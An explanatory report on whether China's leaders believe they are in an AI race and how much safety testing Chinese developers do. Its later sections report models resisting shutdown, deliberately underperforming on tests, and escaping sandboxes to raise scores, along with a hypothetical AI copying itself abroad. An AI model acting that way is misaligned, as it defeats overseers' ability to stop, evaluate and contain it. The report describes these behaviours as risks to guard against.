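# Would China cut safety corners to win an AI race, and could multilateral agreements prevent it?

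## What is the worry about China, speed and AI safety?

Companies in the United States and China are building increasingly capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Many researchers and officials fear that this rivalry will make AI systems less safe. In particular, some fear that China's leaders might decide they must have the most powerful AI first and give up safety work to get it. American politicians and companies often cite this fear when they oppose AI regulation, arguing that a country that slows down alone might lose the lead to one that doesn't. Whether the fear is well founded depends mostly on what China's leaders believe, and outsiders know less about that than the confident tone of the debate suggests.

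### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. A firm with such a system could put it to work as an accountant, a programmer or a chemist without building a new one for each job. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work; imagine a system that finishes in a week a research programme that would occupy a large institute for a decade. (Since 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, which is a much looser thing.)

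The safety tax is what a developer gives up to make such systems safe. Suppose a company delays a finished model's release for three months so that testers can find out whether it would help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. The tax is the delay, the testers' salaries, and any usefulness the model loses when its developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. A developer cuts corners when it avoids this tax, for example by testing for two weeks instead of three months, or by releasing the model to everybody at once when it had planned to start with a small group.

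Some of those tests look for signs of loss of control, which means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. For example, a program set to repair software might copy itself onto servers abroad and keep running after its developers tried to switch it off. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably led three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to back some kind of slowdown. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed inclined to follow them.

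The worry is about a race, meaning a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Ordinary competition between Chinese and American AI firms for customers is not a worry in itself, because it mostly lowers prices, as it does among carmakers.

### Four claims in one

The worry about China sounds like a single proposition. It has four parts, and each can be true or false separately:

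1. Beijing believes that a decisive prize exists: an AI system so powerful that whoever holds it gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. Beijing believes that the prize goes to whoever is first.
3. Beijing believes that safety work would cost it the prize.
4. Beijing acts on that belief, and Chinese developers skip or weaken safety work as a result.

A government could expect AI to matter enormously but see no finish line, only decades of gains spread through factories and hospitals. It could believe there is a finish line but think that crossing it four months late matters little, because a follower can copy the leader. It could be sure that the winner takes everything and still accept a three-month delay for safety, either because it is too far behind for the delay to matter or because a system that escapes its developers' control would not be worth winning. Even leaders who hold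 all the beliefs that favour cutting corners may not act on them, because companies build the models, ministries disagree, and a ruling party that cares about control may balk at a system it cannot control.

The whole story depends on all four claims being true. If each has a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is about 24 percent (0.7⁴). The 70 percent is invented, but people who find each step plausible tend to overestimate the chance that all four are true.

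Developers can also cut corners without believing that the race has a decisive prize. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, mentions evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their strongest ones internally for months. That may well be a safety problem, but firms short of money and customers would be likely to rush anyway, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

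The same four claims can be made about Washington, where some of the evidence is easier to find. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. He came close to saying openly that being first matters and that delay is harmful. But he did not always act on that view, since he also pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. As for the prize itself, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes AGI as an American obsession that Chinese developers discuss much less, with exceptions such as Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba. The speeches and plans of China's leaders are better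 evidence of what they think than the views of company heads.

### How far behind is China?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Published estimates of the gap range from almost none to more than nine months, largely because they measure different things.

The usual way to measure how far a Chinese model trails American ones is to find how long ago an American model reached the same test score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In Epoch's data, for example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

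In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a shorter estimate, that the lag had averaged four months since January. This estimate compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and change, with closed models, whose developers keep them private. It is therefore not strictly a comparison of China with the United States, though the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data were Chinese.

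Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skill of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported in July 2026 that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The newer GLM-5.3 did not continue this narrowing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's cyber index and placed it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

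Headlines in the same months described near parity. In April, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in a report on Stanford University's annual AI Index that China had nearly closed the performance gap. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and by August it was third on one ranking, behind two Anthropic models (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). According to Inc. Russia, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at about 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent by the autumn. The state-owned China Daily gave a similar figure of 3 percent and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

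These percentages deserve less weight than the estimates in months. When the leading models all score near the top of a test, half a year of progress may add only a point or two. On LiveBench, a public ranking, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a difference of under 3 percent. But in November, on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65. The choice of test also affects estimates in months. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. This is probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in an April 2026 evaluation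 that Inc. Russia also cites, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

In the most recent account, at the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, as Chinese labs lost access to rented chips and found American models harder to copy. Part of its case is weak because it presents the six-to-seven-month figure for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general ability, when the figure appears to cover only cyber skills. But nine months is plausible on other grounds. Epoch's seven-month estimate uses public release dates, and the writer for ChinaTalk adds two months, a personal estimate of how long American labs hold finished models before releasing them.

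### Chips and money

China's largest handicap is compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. In manufacturing, the ratio is closer to 50 to one, according to 80,000 Hours. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could fit Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips.

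China's AI runs largely on American hardware, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of the country's AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards, which fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, and one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. The biggest channel is renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase. They planned to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. By November 2026, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rental rules, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it didn't have enough chips.

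In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. These decisions suggest that neither government is sure a few months' lead would decide the AI race. Beijing may be planning for a longer contest, in which having its own chips matters more than a quick gain.

The Institute for Progress estimates that, on compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind. Its researchers think Chinese labs recover about half of that gap through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Each further step in AI ability takes a multiple of the compute, so the lead grows with the number of doublings. The 13 months correspond to a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over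 three months. Recovering six and a half months is therefore like having four times as many chips. Anthropic says its models exchanged more than 151 million messages with Alibaba alone in three months. Brookings is more sceptical about how much copying explains, and points to technical reports in which Chinese labs describe real innovations. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the 50 percent share is thin.

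The US lead in AI spending is as large as its lead in chips. By Brookings' count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by more. Revenue will not close the gap soon, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan named limited capital, alongside export controls, as a reason why Chinese labs, especially start-ups, lack compute. These figures are for companies and exclude any spending by the Chinese state.

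### "China won't slow down"

In American politics, the worry is used mostly as an argument against regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries. A month later, in its advice to the US government on the national AI plan, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on this style of argument, contains both quotations. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters warned the United States needed to avoid losing the race to China. The measure did not become law.

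Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of the premise even though he favors slowing down. In September 2026 he argued for pacing AI development, but only as far as the American lead allows. Beyond that, he wrote, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Anthropic urges tighter controls on chips and on distillation so that democracies are well ahead by 2028. The company also has a commercial stake in limiting Chinese competition. When Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same online coffee shop, the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3, El Financiero reports.

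None of these statements comes with evidence about Beijing's beliefs. They present China's ambition and its closeness to the United States in AI as proof that it would refuse to slow down. A seven-month lag shows how soon a Chinese lab could match today's American models, but not whether the government would drop safety tests to get there sooner.

Critics challenge the argument in two ways that do not fit together well. Abiri holds that a lead gained through deregulation is worthless because it disappears within months, and cites a performance gap that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentages of this kind make rivals look closer than they are. The analysis in ChinaTalk assumes a more durable lead and concludes that the United States could safely give up some of it. If Chinese labs gain six months from following American ones, American labs that held back each new model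 for six months longer would also deprive their followers of six months of material, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or research methods would shrink the lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

Some people in Washington wanted stricter export controls first and slower AI development afterwards. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking some of them how big a lead would be enough to make Washington comfortable. No one had a clear answer.

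## Does China's leadership think it must win a race to general AI?

China's leaders probably don't think they must win a race to general AI, judging by what they have published and where they have put their money. They often say they want China to lead the world in AI, but they mostly describe leading in its use in factories, hospitals and public offices. Their main plans mention general AI only as something for researchers to explore. Some analysts read the same documents and conclude that Beijing is already racing to build it. The disagreement is partly over how to translate one Chinese term and partly over how much public plans reveal of what leaders privately intend.

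### Who would decide

Xi Jinping and the small group of senior Communist Party officials around him would make the decision. They meet as the Politburo, a body of about two dozen people that regularly reviews the economy and holds study sessions where experts brief members on one subject. A newer party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, works under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. These leaders say they want AI to bring growth and independence from American technology without any loss of social control. They also have a labour problem, because China's population is shrinking and ageing. Enikos.gr, a Greek news site that retold a New York Times report in September 2026, describes Beijing's need for robots to take over the work of people who retire.

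The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns the party's direction into plans, but the ministries that carry them out have their own priorities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants AI in manufacturing, while the Ministry of Science and Technology pays for research, some of it explicitly on general AI. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices the Chinese internet, has been willing to delay products. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but waited months for a licence to offer it to the public, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 essay written as a debate about whether China is racing.

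Outsiders know least about the military, particularly what its generals think about superintelligence. The People's Liberation Army answers to a party commission that Xi chairs, and it wants AI for jobs such as finding targets and steering drones, neither of which requires general AI. According to enikos.gr, a technology park outside Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026 displays chips for nuclear missiles, along with brain implants that might help paralysed people speak.

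Local governments spend heavily on AI, often for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local officials raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without regard for the local grid or actual demand. In January 2026 Xi warned provinces against reckless spending on AI, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). A provincial "AGI initiative" is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing thinks, because provinces have an incentive to use a fashionable label to attract investment.

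Companies build the models, and the state steers them mostly through prices. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, mentions a proposed 20 percent discount for domestic products when the government compares bids, and energy subsidies that reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres running Chinese chips. The 2026 plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects. A government starting a crash programme would more likely make those choices itself.

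### What the plans commit China to

The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its description of research topics includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, argues that the plan made generalisable intelligence a core research target. He later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the Chinese term for AGI, although the phrase he has just quoted contains it. The funding that followed was modest. According to ChinaTalk, China's much-advertised AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

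In October 2018 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. But Beijing's priorities at the time were applications such as face recognition, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

China's top leaders first mentioned general AI in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo stressed its development. The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in which *tongyong* means something like "for general use". The term can mean either AGI as American labs understand it or general-purpose AI, which would include a chatbot that drafts letters and fixes code, even if it does both less well than a person. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained the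 term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The party's media often clarify important phrases in this way, so the article is good evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI.

At the next Politburo study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi came closer to saying that being first matters. Johnson translates his words as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but "decisive" is Johnson's addition. The Chinese phrase means roughly to take the early opening and gain an edge, and Johnson translates it more mildly a few paragraphs later. Officials also express a wish to be early in other industries, and the phrase doesn't imply a race with a finish line. Xi also asked for better basic theory and for AI hardware and software under China's own control. Johnson quotes no mention of general AI from the session, but infers one from the party's older phrase "new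 generation AI", which he says has included generalisable intelligence since 2017.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The milestones are targets for how widely people and organisations use AI, and a country could meet them without building AGI. Some of the plan's language is grand, such as its promise of a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". Johnson concludes that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but none of the passages he quotes uses the term for general AI.

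He also cites a meeting at the industry ministry that June, where officials told the sector to coordinate its work on "general large models and industry-specific large models". The word for "general" is again *tongyong*, and the contrast with "industry-specific" makes clear that it means general-purpose.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. The plan calls for a national network of computing power and for exploring the construction of very large computing clusters. On general AI, it calls only for "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", in the translation by Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum. She points out that the government's 2026 work report,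 which covers the year ahead, does not mention general AI. The leadership apparently wants to explore general AI over the five years of the plan but did not consider it urgent enough to include in the tasks for 2026.

The plan does contain combative language about international competition, such as "storm heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa compares it with the American AI plan, whose stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Official language makes Washington look keener to race than Beijing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a clip on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026),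 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". None of the Chinese plans quoted above is as blunt about general AI.

### The case that Beijing is not racing

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon. These advisers see current AI methods as promising but probably not enough. If the leadership hears this, it has little reason to race, because buying more chips this year does not help much if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that it is unclear whether they even want it. The leaders do want an economy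 that relies less on cheap exports, and wider use of AI would help with that.

Not all advisers fit this description. Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong", and called it a commanding height in the competition between great powers. That sounds much like the view in San Francisco's AI industry.

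Budgets are better evidence of the leadership's priorities than articles. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, together with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the projects' target was data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and more. Planned spending on Stargate, the American data-centre project for OpenAI, was $100 billion a year.

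The Chinese state's investment in AI over a longer period is also small compared with private investment in the US. Enikos.gr cites an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. The Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025, and these promises could narrow the gap considerably, depending on how many years they cover.

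ChinaTalk's Believer objects that China builds small clusters because American export controls have left it short of chips. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for ten clusters of 100,000. The chips' owners had scattered them across many small data centres, where a lot of them sat underused. If China's leaders thought the winner would take everything, gathering those chips in a few places would be an obvious first move.

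This is the strongest evidence against a race, though it has weaknesses. Chips from different makers are hard to run as one machine, and the new five-year plan calls for more central coordination of compute. Schaefer thinks this coordination is meant to use existing compute more efficiently by sending work to idle data centres, because Beijing can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips. Beijing's decision to hold back purchases of Nvidia's H200 also suggests that it was in no desperate hurry.

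China's support for open-weight models is harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research, and a government that expected one model to decide the race would be unlikely to let its companies release their best models. But openness can also help a country that is behind, by attracting users and outside developers who would otherwise go to the leader. Beijing could also change its mind, since the five-year plan leaves companies free to close their models.

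Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote him as concluding that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, traces the story through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. American AI companies profit from the story, but that doesn't show whether it is true, because lobbyists exaggerate real threats as well as imaginary ones. The history helps explain why Americans believe in the race, but the budgets are more useful for judging what Beijing believes.

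### The case that it is, or is beginning to

Johnson's best point is that Beijing can spread AI through the economy and do frontier research at the same time. Its leaders have asked for both since at least 2018. He is right that China's interest in adoption need not replace an interest in AGI, although Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write as if it does. Adoption earns money and political support, and both can help sustain research. Still, a state can pursue general AI for decades as one aim among many without believing that anyone is about to win a race to it.

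Much of his evidence comes from below the national level. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to pool compute, open up training data and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai followed in 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into five subfields, one of them brain-inspired. Anhui province helped run a national competition with more than 300 teams, and subsidies of up to several million for some winners who moved there. These programmes show that parts of the Chinese state take general AI seriously as a research subject, though the Anhui competition looks more like ordinary regional development policy.

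When a national text doesn't mention AGI, Johnson tends to treat it as implied. He describes Xi's 2018 speech as "a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". This makes his argument hard to test, because if a text counts as evidence of a drive towards AGI whether or not it mentions AGI, it is hard to imagine what text would count as evidence against it.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two state-funded research groups that are using Wuhan as a test bed for what they call AGI. Their approach is "embodiment", in which an AI system learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings, whereas a large language model learns mainly from a fixed stock of text. One group, led by Peking University, has built a "social simulator", a virtual society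 of millions of people in which officials could try out policies and look for early signs of trouble. China's main research funder included this kind of simulation in its January 2025 guide for AGI research. The system's builders hope it will help manage the city and become more intelligent as it does so.

So the central government supports work towards AGI in Wuhan, at least as research, but the effort looks small for an attempt to win a race. Hannas and colleagues report that Wuhan's computing networks were due to reach a combined 30 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). If that figure refers to the kind of arithmetic normally used in AI training, the entire city would have the equivalent of roughly 12,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. American companies have been building clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

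Hannas and colleagues would reply that chip counts are the wrong measure, because the Wuhan groups hope embodiment will need much less data and computing power. The groups could be right, and if so, outsiders who watch only for giant data centres would overlook the most important Chinese project. But even if the method works, that wouldn't show that China's government is racing. For that claim, Hannas and colleagues rely mostly on the institutes' ambitions and on the report's own statement that AGI is a national goal.

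Company founders talk about AGI much more openly. "Our destination is AGI," says DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and the head of MiniMax has compared the road to it with the Long March. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing in January 2026, where Yang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke. Brookings' description of an industry that seldom talks about AGI seems out of date, or at least too simple. Some are doubtful, including Baidu's head, Robin Li, who has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

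Early in 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that the company's ultimate goal was AGI. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He originally gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba promised more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. This is a large investment by Chinese standards, but at about $17.5 billion a year it is less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024.

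Johnson takes Wu's statements and DeepSeek's success as signs that the party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. This reading overstates company heads' influence over China's rulers. Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, but the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. The government's work report, published soon afterwards, mentioned AI Plus, the use of large models, and AI-equipped phones and computers. If Liang had asked for a national AGI programme, he didn't get one. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had a premier's favour in 2013, but the later crackdown on technology firms still targeted the company.

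### What public documents can hide

China's five-year plans are better evidence of its leaders' priorities than their public reassurances are. The plans are instructions that officials use to decide what to fund, so leaders who disguised their priorities in them would mislead their own bureaucracy. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science policy, has said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses this remark as diplomacy, which is a reasonable suspicion.

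But leaders can give secret orders, and a small classified project could leave no trace in the plans. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China isn't obviously acting as if it were trying to beat the US to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A large project would be harder to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers.

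Public evidence shows that China isn't racing now more clearly than it shows why. Xi might privately think that superintelligence will decide the future balance of power, but that China is too far behind to race for it now. He would then prioritize domestic chips, encourage companies to use AI widely, and support several lines of research in case one worked. From outside, this would look almost exactly like the policy of a leader who thought AGI was a distant fantasy, but the two leaders would behave very differently if China suddenly had enough chips.

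### After the stronger American models

American developers released much stronger models in 2026, which gave China's leaders a reason to reconsider. Xi's most prominent statement on AI that summer was his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. He called AI a new engine of growth, praised AI Plus and announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. He also said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He did not mention AGI or superintelligence by name, but he asked how people would get along with "thinking machines" and called for measures to prevent loss of control. He or his speechwriters therefore seem to expect AI to do more than improve manufacturing. But the speech is weak evidence about strategy, because he was addressing a foreign audience and promoting China as a generous partner.

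The statement from the Politburo's July 30 meeting is more useful, because it was written for officials at home. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet that relayed the state news agency's report, the leaders called for deeper implementation of AI Plus, new forms of "intelligent economy" and a better system of AI governance. National Business Daily's headline on the April 28 Politburo meeting had nearly the same wording, but with AI Plus implemented "fully" rather than "deeply", and "AI governance" rather than an "AI governance system". In July the leaders also called for breakthroughs in frontier technologies, without saying which ones.

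Officials closely watch small changes in these formulas, so three months of almost identical wording suggests that the leadership had not publicly changed course. The evidence is limited because the July statement was mostly about the economy, and a secret AI programme would be unlikely to appear in it.

Xi's remarks about resources are the best evidence of a shift in 2026. In its 2025 debate, ChinaTalk listed the lack of any "whole nation" effort to centralise resources among its reasons for doubting that China was racing. In January 2026 Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and, according to TechRadar, stressed a whole-of-nation approach to building up domestic technology. At the technology park in February he said that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. This is language that suits a crash programme, but in the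 January speech he was discussing bottlenecks in Chinese technology, grouped AI with quantum computing and biotechnology, and told provinces not to waste money.

As of September, the New York Times, as retold by enikos.gr, still described China's leadership as putting practical uses of AI ahead of AGI. Beijing showed no more interest than Washington in the slowdown some American companies were proposing, but a government can refuse to slow down simply because it wants economic growth. Xi's statements in 2026 point to a bigger state effort to replace American technology, but they add little evidence that he is racing for general AI.

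## How much safety work is done in China today?

Chinese AI developers do a lot of compulsory testing for forbidden content. They do much less about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen or one that escapes its developers' control, and most of that work is voluntary. This limits how much safety work they could drop in a race. But the situation changed quickly in 2026, when regulators began to write about AI systems breaking out of test environments and one leading company delayed publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) for safety reasons.

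### What a company must do before release

China's main rules on generative AI, which cover chatbots and tools that produce images or video, took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer such a service to the public goes through four steps:

1. The company tests its model against a standard from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer.
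2. The company sends its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and registers its algorithm.
3. Officials review the documents and may put their own questions to the model before they let the company launch.
4. The company labels what the model produces. Since September 2025 it has had to put a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden marker in the file's metadata.

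The 31 risks are mostly about content and ordinary legal harms. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets, breaches of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A model that won't discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square does better on these tests but is no less likely to help a hacker. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to confuse protecting people with protecting the party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

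Some of the content work may still help with serious dangers. A company that already has a testing team, a bank of questions and a method for training refusals can extend them to cover nerve agents.

A bigger gap is that the process covers only services offered to the public. A company or ministry could train a much stronger model and use it internally, for instance to speed up its own AI research, without going through these steps. In a race, the most dangerous systems would probably be internal, at least at first.

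The CAC has been cautious about adding to these rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as having "not rushed to issue new hard laws" and keeping its influence through TC260's yearly guidance. Some later restrictions, such as a ban on AI partners for minors, deal with social harm.

China's rules for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a danger of agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September Reuters report in The Standard. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national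 standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first.

An earlier report from China's standards body proposed eight standards for agents and prioritized six of them for the next one or two years, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter. Most of the report's concerns were practical, such as leaked data and agents using tools without permission. But it also proposed limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene, both of which would matter if an agent resisted its operators.

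### What officials say about loss of control

Chinese officials have warned in writing since 2024 that people might lose control of AI. The warnings appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has updated every September. According to The Standard, TC260 said in the first version that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing so.

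Version 2.0 also made "preventing loss of control" a governance principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily reports that he saw the framework's purpose as guarding national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The committee also sorted risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

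The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14 and is more concrete. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working after users told them to stop. Other models reportedly did worse on tests on purpose when they recognised that they were being tested, and some broke out of isolated environments into real systems to raise their scores. The committee also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict or control. American safety researchers worry about the same behaviour.

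The framework is weaker as a constraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 was not binding, though it might preview later standards and regulations. Version 3.0 continues the same series of guidance. Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority. They include a promise to study common guidelines on catastrophic risks, but no order to stop a dangerous project. The committee also defines risk very broadly, listing foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips.

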